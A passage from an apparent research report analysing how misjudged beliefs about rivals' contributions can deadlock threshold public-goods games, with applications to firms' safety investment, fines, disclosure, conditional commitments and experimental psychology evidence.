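With the errors reversed, a contributor continues when the true share is above 27 per cent, and a non-contributor joins only when it is above 67 per cent. Between these figures, nobody has a reason to change, because contributors believe that the group will reach the threshold with their help and non-contributors believe that it will fall short even if they join. Santos and colleagues call this range the neutral region.

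Any share in the region can persist, so a population's final share depends on its starting share. Nearly half of the random groups reach the threshold at the top of the region, compared with about one in 500 at the bottom. A population that starts at 40 per cent stays there, with an average payoff of about −0.1, slightly worse than if nobody contributed.

Under false consensus, nothing pushes the population back within the neutral region if a few players change their choice for unrelated reasons. In simulations of 1,000 players, runs with false consensus stayed in this region for a time before drifting to one of its edges and then to full contribution or none. Runs with false uniqueness that started with an intermediate number of contributors remained stuck with a mix of contributors and non-contributors. Chance can therefore break the deadlock more easily under false consensus than under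 false uniqueness.

False consensus is also easier to imagine among firms than false uniqueness. A firm that spends heavily on safety may assume that any serious competitor does the same, and one that spends little may assume that other firms' talk of safety is mostly public relations.

### Why the same fine works on one deadlock and not another

A regulator might try to break a deadlock by fining non-contributors. Santos and colleagues added a fine equal to a fraction ι of the cost of contributing, so at ι = 1 the fine cancels everything a player saves by not contributing. They then ran computer simulations of populations of 100 players, who occasionally made mistakes or chose at random, and measured the fraction of groups that reached the threshold.

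Nearly all groups with no bias succeeded without a fine, as did nearly all groups with over-trust when *f* was 1.5. Groups with false consensus needed a fine to succeed, and groups with false uniqueness needed a heavier one. Fines were largely ineffective for groups with under-trust.

The payoff rule helps explain the difference between the two deadlocks. With a fine, a player can expect a smaller share of players to contribute and still find that contributing is in their interest.

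| Fine as a share of the cost | Share a player must believe in before contributing |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 100% | 0% |

Suppose that 60 per cent of a population contributes at first and that estimates of that share are again off by 20 points. With false consensus, the share stays at 60 per cent. Non-contributors think it is 40 per cent, and they start contributing once the fine reaches about 56 per cent of the cost. With false uniqueness, the share has fallen to 50 per cent by the time the regulator acts. Contributors think it is 30 per cent, so the fine has to reach about 91 per cent of the cost before they stop dropping out.

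Which bias calls for the heavier fine depends on how many people contribute at first, so a regulator could not assume that it is always false uniqueness. If only 40 per cent had contributed at first, false consensus would have kept the share there. Non-contributors would have thought it was 20 per cent and would have needed a fine of about 99 per cent. False uniqueness would have raised the share to 50 per cent, where a fine of 91 per cent is still enough. Santos and colleagues likewise limit their ranking to the parameters they analysed, in particular the high threshold of eight.

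Fines fail against under-trust because players who expect almost nobody to contribute see almost no chance of reaching the threshold. They see contributing as just a cost, so only a fine nearly as large as that cost will change their choice. The simulation used errors of 0.6, three times the 0.2 in the paper's detailed plots of the two deadlocks. If an error of 0.6 means 60 percentage points, players would perceive any true share of contributors up to 60 per cent as zero. Fines might work much better against milder under-trust.

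Correcting the players' beliefs led to high group success in some cases where small fines did not. Santos and colleagues did not compare what the two policies would cost.

### The same names in psychology

Psychologists use some of these terms differently, which matters when using their findings to decide which deadlock an industry is in. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the field, false uniqueness usually means seeing oneself as better than the average person on a positive attribute, such as honesty or driving ability. In the model, the term has nothing to do with merit, and non-contributors have false uniqueness too. The model's meaning is closer to the one in *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes*, where people with false uniqueness believe their view is less widespread than it is.

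Pluralistic ignorance, a related term, means in the review that a group misjudges itself on average, for example when most members privately support a change but believe most others oppose it. Vasconcelos and Santos, in a short summary of their paper, use the term for what the paper calls false uniqueness. But if supporters and opponents of a change both underestimate its support, their error would count as under-trust in the model. A survey that reports pluralistic ignorance may therefore be evidence for either bias.

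False consensus also means something different in psychology than in the model. Psychologists use the term for a correlation in which people who do something give higher estimates of how many others do it than people who don't. According to the review, a group can show this pattern and still be wrong on average. Suppose that 60 per cent of firms invest in safety, that those firms put the figure at 50 per cent, and that the rest put it at 30 per cent. A psychologist would find false consensus, because the investing firms give the higher estimate. In the model, the same industry would be classed as under-trust, because both estimates are too low.

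With the tipping point at 47 per cent, this industry is deadlocked. Firms that invest think the share investing is just above the tipping point and continue, while the others think it is far below and stay out. The same is true at any actual share between 57 and 77 per cent. In general, contributors continue when the true share is above 47 per cent minus χ, and non-contributors join when it is above 47 per cent minus δ. If contributors give the higher estimate, there is a range in which nobody moves. If non-contributors do, there is a range in which everyone wants to switch. The average of the two errors, χ and δ, determines whether that range is high or low.

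Santos and colleagues focus on errors of equal size, with the same or opposite signs, so their main plots leave out mixed cases like this one. A survey would have to report the estimates of investing and non-investing firms separately to find such a deadlock. An industry-wide average of firms' estimates would show that they are too pessimistic, but not whether they are stuck.

### From a large population to a few competitors

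The model describes large populations whose members meet in changing groups. An industry is usually one small group with the same members each year, but both deadlocks can still occur in it. Suppose an industry has 11 firms, each with a threshold of eight, and each firm feels certain of its estimate. A firm then invests if it believes that at least seven of the other ten do.

Suppose six of eleven firms invest, and each firm misjudges the number of investing rivals by two. Under false consensus, an investing firm has five investing rivals but believes it has seven, so it continues. A firm that does not invest has six investing rivals but believes it has four, so it stays out. The industry remains two firms short of the threshold of eight. Under false uniqueness, the six investing firms believe they have only three investing rivals and stop, while the other five believe they have eight and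 start. If all the firms act at once, the number investing alternates between five and six each year and never reaches eight.

Firms in a small industry could often discover the mistake. If six firms pay for a shared reporting system and it never works, they will realise that too few have joined. The mistake would be harder to notice if the benefit were a lower chance of a rare disaster, because a year without a disaster looks the same whether or not enough firms have joined.

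The players' errors never shrink in the model. Santos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but cite evidence that wrong expectations can survive repeated interaction. In *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026) model how people's actions, private attitudes and beliefs about others change together. Misperception rises at first, because attitudes change faster than beliefs about other people's attitudes, and then falls until it disappears. In their simulations, this can take hundreds or thousands of rounds of decisions. Firms that set their safety budgets once a year could finish a race long before their errors faded on their own.

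Players in the threshold game also face an all-or-nothing choice, whereas a firm can raise its safety budget by 5 per cent. In a model by Gavrilets and colleagues, social norms and peer pressure can hold a population in a bad equilibrium indefinitely if people must choose between distinct options, but not if they can adjust by degrees. That result may not carry over to a game with a provision threshold. If a safeguard works only when the industry spends enough in total, a slightly larger budget from one firm achieves nothing if the total still falls short. Small steps would help more if each one made the technology a little safer.

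The game also differs from a race in that contributors pay a fixed cost of 1 and do not fall behind anyone. The deadlocks can arise only where firms would invest if they expected enough others to, which excludes a prisoner's dilemma. The model cannot show which of these situations AI companies or other competitors are in. Santos and colleagues suggest that markets could get stuck in such deadlocks, but they have no data on firms. Their evidence of misperception comes from studies of individuals, on matters such as climate change and saving water.

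## Does disclosure end a deadlock or only move the group to another equilibrium?

Telling players in a deadlock the true share of contributors would correct their errors, but would not necessarily lead them all to contribute. Disclosure can end the deadlock if only those errors sustained it. It can also shift the tipping point, which matters if the population is near it. If several equilibria already existed, disclosure can move the group to one of them, possibly the one where nobody contributes. It changes nothing if the players were already right or if the correction is too small to alter anyone's choice.

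Santos and colleagues suggest that better information can prompt collective action, and they support this by comparing populations with and without a bias. The simple payoff rule from the previous section can help answer a different question, which is what happens when the members of a population that is already stuck learn the truth. The rule is a simplification, and the figures derived from it below do not come from Santos and colleagues.

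### One more contributor

With groups of 11 and a provision threshold of eight, the rule puts the tipping point at 47 per cent. If a group needs nine contributors instead, the tipping point rises to 57 per cent. (If the contributor who completes the group also earned the extra return of 1.5, the two figures would be 46 and 56 per cent, and every result below would point the same way.)

Under false uniqueness, with errors of 20 percentage points, contributors keep leaving and non-contributors keep joining. If both reconsider equally often, half the population contributes at any time under either threshold. Now suppose that someone publishes the true share of contributors and keeps it up to date, and that everyone believes it. With a threshold of eight, 50 per cent is above the tipping point, so contributors stay and the others join until everyone contributes. With a threshold of nine, 50 per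 cent is below the tipping point, so contributors still leave, but now nobody replaces them, and contribution falls to zero.

The collapse leaves players slightly better off. With a threshold of nine and half the population contributing, only 3 per cent of groups succeed and players lose 0.16 each on average. Once nobody contributes, they earn nothing but avoid that loss. They would earn 12 each if everyone contributed. Anyone outside the game who benefited from the few successes is worse off.

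The good result with a threshold of eight is fragile. If the published figure were always 5 points too low, players would see 45 per cent instead of 50, and contribution would collapse. The result also depends on how often contributors and non-contributors reconsider. If contributors reconsider twice as often, the share of contributors settles at 33 per cent, and publication leads to collapse even with the lower threshold. If non-contributors reconsider twice as often, the share settles at 67 per cent, and publication leads to full contribution even with the higher threshold.

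Publication must also continue until the share of contributors passes 67 per cent. Above that level, even misled contributors believe the share is above the tipping point, so contribution keeps growing without any published figure. If publication stops when contribution has risen from 50 to only 60 per cent, and players return to their old errors, contributors think the share is 40 per cent. They start leaving again, and contribution drifts back to 50 per cent.

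Only some players have to believe the figure for it to move the whole group. With a threshold of eight, if 35 per cent believe it, they all contribute while the rest remain evenly split. That brings the share contributing to 67.5 per cent, just enough for the rest to follow. With a threshold of nine, 26 per cent are enough to cause the collapse. They all stop contributing, the share falls to 37 per cent, and at that point even non-contributors who overestimate it no longer think it worth joining.

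### Releasing a frozen population

Under false consensus, nobody changes their choice in the neutral region, which runs from 27 to 67 per cent with a threshold of eight and from 37 to 77 per cent with a threshold of nine. After publication, people start changing their choices, and the starting share then determines where the population ends up. The table compares the biases for both thresholds.

| Bias | Share contributing when the figure appears | After publication, threshold of eight | After publication, threshold of nine |
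|---|---|---|---|
| False uniqueness | 50% | Rises to 100% | Falls to 0% |
| False consensus | 40% | Falls to 0% | Falls to 0% |
| False consensus | 52% | Rises to 100% | Falls to 0% |
| False consensus | 60% | Rises to 100% | Rises to 100% |
| Under-trust | 60% | Rises to 100% | Rises to 100% |
| Under-trust | 0% | Stays at 0% | Stays at 0% |
| Over-trust | 40% | Falls to 0% | Falls to 0% |

When the two groups' errors are equal in size, the tipping point is in the middle of the neutral region. If the share of contributors is equally likely to be anywhere in that region, disclosure is as likely to raise it as to lower it. But if contributors overestimate the share by 30 points and non-contributors underestimate it by only 10, the region for a threshold of eight runs from 17 to 57 per cent, and three-quarters of it is below the tipping point. Disclosure is therefore riskier when most of the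 error is optimism among firms that already invest, because that optimism has kept them investing.

To know before publication which side of the tipping point the industry was on, a regulator would need to know both the true share and the tipping point itself. The tipping point depends on the payoffs, and a regulator would probably have better information about budgets than about how much safety each additional dollar buys.

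### Why the truth can hurt an over-trusting group

If everyone underestimates or everyone overestimates the share, disclosure shifts the tipping point. When players underestimate the share by 20 points, accurate figures lower the tipping point from 67 back to 47 per cent, but a declining population recovers only if the figures appear before its share falls below 47 per cent. If the share has already reached zero, publishing it would only confirm the players' pessimism.

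Over-trust lowers the tipping point to 27 per cent, and accurate figures raise it to 47 per cent. A population in which 40 per cent contribute would therefore reach full contribution if the over-trust were left uncorrected, but players stop contributing if they learn the true share. Disclosing accurate figures does no harm once contribution has passed 47 per cent.

The harm also depends on players wanting to contribute to a group that has already reached its threshold. In the version of the game where they would rather not contribute to such a group, over-trust made them stop joining at 73 per cent instead of 93, and accurate figures would lead more of them to join.

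An industry with over-trust might therefore be safer if nobody published its real safety investment. This is a poor argument for secrecy as a general policy, because it applies only to an industry that is between the two tipping points and rising, and because firms that discovered the deception might distrust all later figures. But it does suggest that a regulator should find out what firms believe before correcting them.

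### When the whole industry is one group

All these results rely on large populations that form random groups. When half the population contributes, a player has a 12 per cent chance of being grouped with exactly seven other contributors, the number that makes its own contribution decisive, and that chance makes contributing worthwhile. An industry of 11 firms is a single group, and an exact count of its contributors removes a firm's uncertainty about whether its own contribution is decisive.

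Suppose again that six of 11 firms invest and a safeguard needs eight. If a regulator publishes the number, every firm learns that its own choice cannot bring the total to eight. If firms respond only to the published count, the six stop investing and nobody replaces them. Publishing the count then ends the deadlock, but only because all investment stops, although in a large population 50 per cent investing would have been enough to lead to full contribution.

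If seven firms invest, the result depends on which firm reconsiders first. If it is one of the four that do not invest, it sees seven investing rivals and joins them, after which every other firm wants to invest too. If it is one of the seven, it sees only six investing rivals and stops investing, and the rest follow. If each firm is equally likely to reconsider first, the industry has a 36 per cent chance of reaching full investment.

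Real firms would look further ahead than this. A firm that sees six firms investing may realise that two more would be enough, and that the other ten firms can see this too. It may keep investing in the hope that two rivals will reach the same conclusion and join. Its decision then depends both on how many firms are investing and on how it thinks the others will interpret that number.

### The same fact in a letter and in a newspaper

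In Santos and colleagues' model, each player responds only to its own estimate of the current share, so a private letter to every player would have the same effect as a public announcement. Their effects can differ when players reason about one another.

In the coordination game between firms A and B, each prefers to invest in safety if the other does, but both currently cut safety. A regulator privately and truthfully tells each firm that its rival would invest if it expected the firm to do so. A now knows that B is willing, but B will invest only if it expects A to, and A does not know that B also received a letter. If A thinks that B still regards A as unwilling, A expects B to cut safety, so A does too. B reasons in the same way. Both firms therefore keep cutting safety, even though they know everything the regulator knew.

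If the regulator announces the same fact at a meeting that both firms attend, A knows that B heard it, knows that B knows that A heard it, and so on without end. Game theorists call such a fact common knowledge. Making the fact common knowledge removes the worry that stopped the firms from investing, but it does not guarantee that they will invest, because both firms cutting safety is still an equilibrium.

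Publicizing a fact can therefore change behaviour even when everyone already knows it. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, argue that public information both informs people about the world and serves as a focal point for their beliefs about one another. They cite earlier work in economics showing that a public signal with no bearing on anyone's payoffs can still determine which outcome occurs, because everyone sees it and expects others to act on it. Suppose every firm already knew privately that only 30 per cent of the industry had invested last year. Publishing the figure could still reduce investment, because each firm would now know that all the others had seen the same discouraging number.

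Publishing information can even create several equilibria where there was only one. Morris and Shin summarise a literature on coordination games in which each player chooses between two actions and has imperfect information about the underlying conditions. These games would have several equilibria if the conditions were common knowledge, but they have only one if the players' private information is accurate enough compared with the public information. Better public information could therefore move an industry from one predictable outcome to one where both high and low investment are possible.

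### How much weight a public figure gets

Morris and Shin's own model has a single equilibrium and no tipping point, so it cannot show how a deadlock ends. It shows something else, which is that reasonable people can rely too heavily on a public figure. A large number of players each want to match their action to an unknown state of the world, and also to stay close to what the others do. A player's best response is

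action = (1 − *r*) × (its estimate of the state) + *r* × (the average action it expects),

where *r*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching others. Each player has a private signal and sees a public one. Both are right on average but noisy.

For firms, the state could be the safety budget that the technology's real danger warrants. Say a published estimate puts it at $20 million, a firm's own research suggests $30 million, and the two are equally precise. A firm that cared only about the danger would choose $25 million. A firm with an *r* of 0.75 would choose $22 million.

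This happens because a firm that wants to match its rivals considers both what they believe and what they think others believe. The firm's best estimate of the right budget is $25 million. It cannot see the other firms' research, but they have all read the published estimate of $20 million. The firm therefore expects their average estimate to be $22.5 million, and it expects them to think that everyone else's average is $21.25 million. Each further step halves the distance to $20 million. The firm gives weight to all these steps, and its own research has less influence at each one.

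Any error in the published estimate consequently influences every firm more than it should. In the model, a slightly more precise public signal makes players worse off on average if

α/β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*),

where α is the precision of the public signal and β the precision of each private one (precision is one divided by the variance of the error). Morris and Shin concluded that public bodies should be careful about what they publish when private parties are already well informed.

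Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that this condition is hard to meet. The right-hand side is never larger than one-eighth, which it reaches when *r* is 0.75. Better public information therefore does harm only if it is less than one-eighth as precise as what a single player knows privately. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for central banks, because they spend far more on data than any private firm. With *r* at 0.75, the model gives these average losses.

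| Precision of the public signal relative to a private one | Average loss (no public signal = 1) |
|---|---|
| None published | 1.00 |
| One-eighth | 1.33 |
| One-half | 1.00 |
| Equal | 0.68 |
| Double | 0.41 |

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in their *Social Value of Public Information* reply, accepted Svensson's conclusions. They added that a body deciding whether to publish at all should compare publication with silence, which is a stricter test. Publication does better than silence only if the relative precision of the published information is above 2*r* − 1, which is one-half when *r* is 0.75 and nine-tenths when *r* is 0.95.

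They also dropped the original model's assumption that all errors are independent, since a published estimate may repeat a mistake that private parties already share. In their example, a central bank can publish its best estimate, which contains some of the shared error, or a cruder one that has twice the variance but none of the shared error. When the shared error weighs heavily in the bank's data, the best estimate leads to an average loss of 0.39 and the cruder one to a loss of 0.35. Svensson preferred a version in which the bank's data contain half as much of the shared error, and there the best estimate does much better, with a loss of 0.20. An industry report compiled from the same press coverage and consultants that firms already use could have this problem, while one built from audited accounts should have less of it.

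The debate is only a rough guide to publishing safety figures, because the public signal in these models describes the state of the world and not what rivals invest. Matching other players also has no value to the group in these models, since each player who gains by it does so at someone else's expense. When a safeguard works only if enough firms invest, acting together is valuable in itself, which strengthens the case for publishing. Svensson mentions later extensions of the model in which public information raises welfare for related reasons. But a firm knows its own accident record and test results in detail, while outsiders may know very little, so a crude public estimate of an industry's danger could be much less precise than private knowledge. Morris and Shin also note that if everyone relies on the public figure, private research is less valuable and firms have less reason to pay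 for it.

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, showed that in a wider class of games, strategic complements make players more sensitive to public information and total activity more volatile. Where each firm wants to match the others' safety investment, budgets would tend to rise and fall with the published figures.

### Getting stuck groups out in the laboratory

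Groups that have settled into a bad equilibrium can leave it, but most of the evidence comes from experiments that combined information with money. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, put students in Barcelona and Cleveland into "firms" of four employees who stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, every employee chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours on a shared task, and the lowest choice determined the output. An employee earned

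200 − 5 × (own hours) + *B* × (lowest hours in the firm),

where *B* was a bonus rate that the experimenters set. Economists call this a weak-link game. It is the extreme case of a provision threshold, because a single low choice spoils the result for everyone. All four choosing the same number of hours is an equilibrium, whichever number it is.

The experimenters set the bonus rate at 6 for the first ten rounds to get the firms stuck. At that rate, an employee in a firm where everyone works 0 hours should try 10 only if they are at least 94 per cent sure that each of the other three will do the same. By round 10, at least one employee was choosing 0 hours in 45 of the 58 firms. The experimenters then raised the bonus rate in most firms to 8, 10 or 14, which lowers the required confidence to 85, 79 or 71 per cent.

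Of the 38 stuck firms that got a higher bonus, 15 had all four employees working 40 hours by round 20, and 11 still had at least one employee working zero hours. Larger increases did not help more. Seven of the 24 stuck firms with the largest bonus recovered fully, compared with eight of the 14 with a smaller one. If the bonus had worked only by making effort more profitable, firms with the largest one should have recovered most often. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase served mainly as a signal to start again together. Everyone in the firm saw it at the same moment and knew that the others had seen it.

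A signal without a bonus increase did not end the deadlock. In ten firms, the experimenters paused the game after round 10 and announced that the bonus was unchanged. Employees' average effort rose from 9 to about 16 hours but had returned to its old level by round 15, and the lowest effort in the firm hardly changed.

A temporary bonus increase can move a group to an equilibrium that it keeps afterwards, though not reliably. In ten firms, the bonus rate rose to 14 for ten rounds and then returned to 6. In eight of them, the lowest choice was above zero when the rate was cut. Two of these eight stayed at 40 hours throughout, and in the other six at least one employee reduced effort immediately. Two of those six returned to their earlier level because the remaining employees held steady, while four settled lower. Employees who raised their effort gave up somewhat sooner in firms that had been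 stuck for 20 rounds than in firms stuck for ten.

### Seeing who else is trying

All the employees in that experiment could see the four choices, without names, after each round. *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations* (2004), by the same two economists, tested how much this mattered. It compared 39 groups, some of which saw all four choices and some only the lowest.

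In 19 of the groups, the bonus rate started at 6 and rose to 10 after ten rounds. While the rate was 6, effort was low and almost the same under both kinds of feedback. When the rate rose, the lowest effort chosen increased by a similar amount under both. The lowest effort then levelled off after one round under limited feedback, but kept rising under full feedback as the slower employees caught up.

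The difference came from the employees who had moved first. An employee who works 40 hours and learns only that the lowest choice was zero cannot tell whether one colleague is holding the firm back or all three are. With full feedback, the employee can see when two others are also at 40, and then has a reason to wait for the last one. Employees who had worked more than the minimum usually cut their effort in the next round, but the average cut was 75 per cent larger with limited feedback. The slower employees behaved much the same under both kinds of feedback.

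In the other 20 groups, the bonus rate started at 10 and fell to 6 for the last ten rounds. Full feedback raised effort from the start but did not significantly change how groups responded to the cut. Most groups that had learned to work together continued to do so after the cut, with or without full feedback.

Brandts and Cooper disclosed a list of everyone's investment without names, which is close to what an industry body could publish. The results favour publishing the distribution over a single summary figure. An average would not solve the problem in a weak-link game. A firm with three employees at 40 hours and one at 0 has the same average as a firm with four at 30, but the first produces nothing extra and the second does well. The experiment also suggests publishing failed attempts. A firm that raised its safety budget and saw no improvement in the industry's record may persist if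 it learns that several rivals did the same.

But full feedback did not help groups escape failure while the incentive to cooperate was weak. Each group also had the same kind of feedback throughout, so the experimenters never gave new information to a group that was already stuck. The employees were not in a race either, so none of them gained when a colleague worked less, whereas a technology company might gain when a rival slows down to test its product.

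### Disclosing what firms would do

An industry could publish what its members would invest if others did, instead of what they invest now. In the deadlocks above, the published share is sometimes discouraging even though every player would prefer full contribution. The players' willingness to contribute if others did would be more encouraging.

Wolff (2025) tested disclosure among individuals in a one-shot public goods game. Participants first stated how much they would contribute for each possible contribution by others. Some then saw the other players' statements. Disclosure brought contributions closer to the equilibria that the statements implied. Where there were several equilibria, the results gave some support to the idea that people choose the one best for everyone, but about a fifth chose the one with the lowest contributions and another fifth chose an intermediate one. If each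 member of a weak-link group of four independently had a one-in-five chance of choosing the lowest level, the group would avoid that level only 41 per cent of the time.

A stated preference also binds nobody. A firm could instead make a binding conditional commitment, such as a contract to invest in a safeguard if, and only if, at least seven of its ten rivals do. If the provision threshold is eight, a firm that signs never pays for a safeguard that fails, so it loses nothing by signing even if it expects few others to. It no longer needs to believe that 47 per cent of players will contribute.

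Such contracts could also work in the prisoner's dilemma, where accurate information about a rival doesn't change either firm's choice. If A and B each sign a commitment to invest if the other does, both invest and get 3 instead of 1. If only A signs, neither invests and A is no worse off. The contract must specify that both firms invest whenever their conditions can be met together, because two promises of "I will if you will" are also kept when neither invests.

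Two recent theoretical papers extend the idea to larger groups and to contributions of any size. In *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025), players simultaneously submit binding rules that set their own contributions according to what the others contribute. The paper proves that an outcome is stable against any group jointly changing its rules exactly when it is in the core, meaning that no group could do better by breaking away and acting alone. Players can reach these outcomes through simple individual learning. In an early draft, *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, Oechssler (2026) studies players who revise such commitments over repeated rounds. If they make only changes that raise their own payoff and that others cannot exploit, contributions converge to a level at which nobody can gain without someone else losing.

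Neither scheme needs a central authority to impose an agreement, but both need binding commitments. Someone would have to check how much each firm had spent on safety before the others' conditions took effect. Otherwise, a firm could relabel ordinary engineering as safety work and trigger its rivals' safety spending without doing any itself.

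## Are people wrong about how much others contribute, and does correcting them change what they do?

Disclosure can correct beliefs only if people misjudge one another. Most of the evidence comes from studies of individuals, such as students, shoppers and donors, not from firms. People in these studies are often wrong about each other, though seldom in the way false uniqueness requires. Correcting their beliefs changed their behaviour in some experiments and had no clear effect in others.

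### The sandwich board

The term "false consensus" goes back to *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977). Ross and his colleagues asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half. Each student agreed or refused in private and then estimated what share of their peers would agree.

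| Board | Share who agreed | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's" | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| "Repent" | 50% | 64% | 23% |

With both boards, the students who agreed gave a higher estimate of how many would agree than those who refused, which is false consensus as psychologists define it. In the game model, only the "Repent" result is false consensus, because those who agreed guessed too high and those who refused guessed too low. With "Eat at Joe's", both groups guessed too low, which is under-trust.

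Ross and colleagues recognized that their effect was relative. Abusive and non-abusive parents might both underestimate how common child abuse is, they noted, and their hypothesis required only that abusive parents give the higher estimate. In another of their studies, 320 students each read about one of four imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to contest a speeding ticket. In every dilemma, students who chose an option estimated that it was more popular than students who rejected it did. But when their estimates were compared with the students' actual choices, the two groups erred in opposite directions in only two dilemmas, and in one of those only barely.

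People can also overestimate or underestimate how common an everyday purchase is, depending on whether they made it themselves. Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, describes a study in which 42 per cent of people had bought laundry detergent. Buyers thought 69 per cent of others had bought it, and non-buyers thought 29 per cent had.

### The search for false uniqueness

There is less evidence for false uniqueness. Suls and Wan looked for it in a 1987 study of fear and people's estimates of how many others shared that fear. According to *False Consensus About False Consensus* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2013), Suls and Wan proposed that people protect their self-esteem by thinking that their desirable traits are rare. A 1988 follow-up study of habits that protect health gave this idea inconsistent support.

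Galesic and colleagues suspected that the wording of the question could produce either false consensus or false uniqueness. They asked 104 people about ten characteristics, including belief in God and smoking. Some participants estimated how many people had each characteristic, some estimated how many lacked it, and some did both. People who had been without money for food in the past year appeared to show false uniqueness when they estimated how many others had been in the same position, and false consensus when they estimated how many had not.

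Their explanation is that people think of acquaintances who fit the question and fail to recall some of them. Suppose that half of everyone's acquaintances contribute to some cause, and that people recall only 80 per cent of those they try to count. A contributor asked what share of acquaintances contribute says 40 per cent. A non-contributor asked what share don't contribute also says 40 per cent, which implies that 60 per cent do. The contributor therefore seems to give the lower estimate of contributors, a sign of false uniqueness, although both know the same kind of people and have equally good memories. If each estimates the other group instead, the same forgetting looks like false consensus. A survey of competitors would need to ask everyone the same question, and preferably ask for both percentages.

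*The Liberal Illusion of Uniqueness* offers more direct evidence from two studies that compared people's estimates of their political group's views with the views the group actually held. Liberals underestimated how similar they were to other liberals, while moderates and conservatives overestimated their similarity to their own groups. The paper attributes the difference to liberals' stronger wish to feel unique.

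Even this result does not amount to false uniqueness in the game model, which requires non-contributors to give higher estimates of others' contributions than contributors do. Most studies find the reverse. Among individuals, the evidence so far makes it more plausible that false consensus keeps people from changing their choices, or that under-trust keeps them from contributing more, than that false uniqueness keeps everybody switching.

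### A ban on showers

The field study *Perceptions of a fluid consensus* (Monin and Norton, 2003) examined a real contribution to a public good, not showering during a water shortage. It surveyed 415 people over five days, during a ban on showering and just after the ban ended. During the ban, people who showered thought showering was more common than non-showerers thought it was, which is the usual false consensus effect.

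People also underestimated how common the desirable behaviour was when most people were doing it. They underestimated how many people were going without showers during the ban and how many were showering after it. Monin and Norton called this a uniqueness bias. But since respondents in general underestimated compliance with the ban, the finding corresponds more closely to under-trust in the game model.

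Respondents also misjudged each other's motives. They thought that people who obeyed the ban cared far more about the community than people who broke it, but the two groups' own reports did not differ that much. Those who showered believed that others who showered cared less than they did, while those who went without believed that others who went without cared more than they did. An observer who knows what a competitor does may therefore still be wrong about what it would be willing to do.

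Pluralistic ignorance, in which a group misjudges itself as a whole, is easy to mistake for false uniqueness. Suppose 70 per cent of a group would contribute, but everyone guesses 50 per cent. The willing underestimate their share of the group, so a researcher who questioned only them would report false uniqueness. The unwilling think they are half the group when they are 30 per cent, and a researcher who questioned only them would report false consensus, although everyone has made the same mistake.

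*Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) surveyed 467 farmers and 1,200 other people in Ireland. Both groups underestimated how worried the public was about climate change and how willing it was to act, which is pluralistic ignorance. They also showed a stronger pattern of false consensus, in which people who were more willing to act thought others were more willing too.

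### When your own choice is evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that false consensus need not be an error, because people can rationally treat their own answer as a sample of one. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) builds on this argument. Someone who draws a blue chip from an urn should expect more blue chips in it than someone who draws a red one. Likewise, someone who contributes has learned that at least one member of the population contributes.

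The size of the reasonable difference depends on what else a person knows. Suppose that someone considers every share of contributors from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely before looking at their own choice. By Bayes's rule, a contributor should then estimate the share at two-thirds and a non-contributor at one-third. If both also see the choices of *n* randomly selected others, the difference between their estimates should shrink to

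1/(*n* + 3).

Two sensible people with no other information would give estimates 33 percentage points apart. With information about four others, the difference would be 14 points, and with information about twenty, about 4. In the sandwich-board experiment, students who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of others would agree, on average across the two boards, while those who refused estimated 33 per cent. That difference of 29 points is close to the 33 expected with no other information.

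Reasonable estimates can still be wrong. If half of a population contributes, contributors who estimate two-thirds are too high and non-contributors who estimate one-third are too low, and these opposite errors can keep both groups from changing what they do. Dawes's argument matters more for whether better information would correct them. If people are drawing a sensible conclusion from little evidence, they should revise it when they see better evidence, but they may not if they cannot stop projecting their own choice onto others.

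Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, replied that people do project their own views onto others too much. They had 122 Brown University students agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality test and then estimate how many people would agree with each. Students tended to overestimate agreement more for statements they agreed with themselves, so their own answers were biasing their estimates.

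Some of the students read a warning about the bias before estimating, some saw the true percentage after each estimate, and some received both. None of this significantly reduced the bias. However, students who saw the true percentage for a statement had already made their estimate, so it could only teach them to be more careful with the next one. In a later experiment, Krueger and Clement gave participants the answers of 20 randomly chosen others, who all agreed with one another, and still found bias. By the formula above, people's own answers should have moved their estimates by only about 4 points.

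### Information on a silver platter

Engelmann and Strobel's *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (2001) reports a different result when economists paid people for accuracy. Groups of 16 made simple choices, such as whether to take their payment now or a month later with 10 per cent interest. In half the rounds, they saw what four randomly selected participants had chosen before estimating the choices of the rest. In those rounds, they gave their own choice less weight than the information about others, which is the opposite of false consensus.

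Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, then tested whether the information had to be easy to see. At the University of Bonn, 128 students, in groups of four, each began with €10 and decided whether to hold a lottery. Each lottery cost every member of the group €2 and paid €10 to one of them at random. The students then estimated how many of the 12 people in the other three groups had chosen a lottery and earned €15 if they were exactly right.

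Some students learned how many members of their own group had chosen a lottery. Others learned only their own payoff, from which they could work out the number. For example, a student who chose a lottery and ended with €16 must have won once while two lotteries took place, so exactly one other member had chosen a lottery.

Members of the same group who had the same information should have given similar estimates. But when students had only their payoffs, those who chose a lottery gave a higher average estimate than those who didn't in all ten groups whose members had made different choices. The difference was more than three people out of 12 in six of these groups, compared with only one of the nine mixed groups where students saw the number itself. Students who had to work out the number from their payoffs spent less time on their estimates, an average of 59 seconds compared with 77, which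 suggests that most never tried to do so.

Another 32 students estimated the number for their own group before they saw the actual number. Most expected others to choose as they had. Even though they had already stated a guess, all eight who had guessed too high lowered their estimates for the other groups after seeing the actual number, and all 13 who had guessed too low raised theirs.

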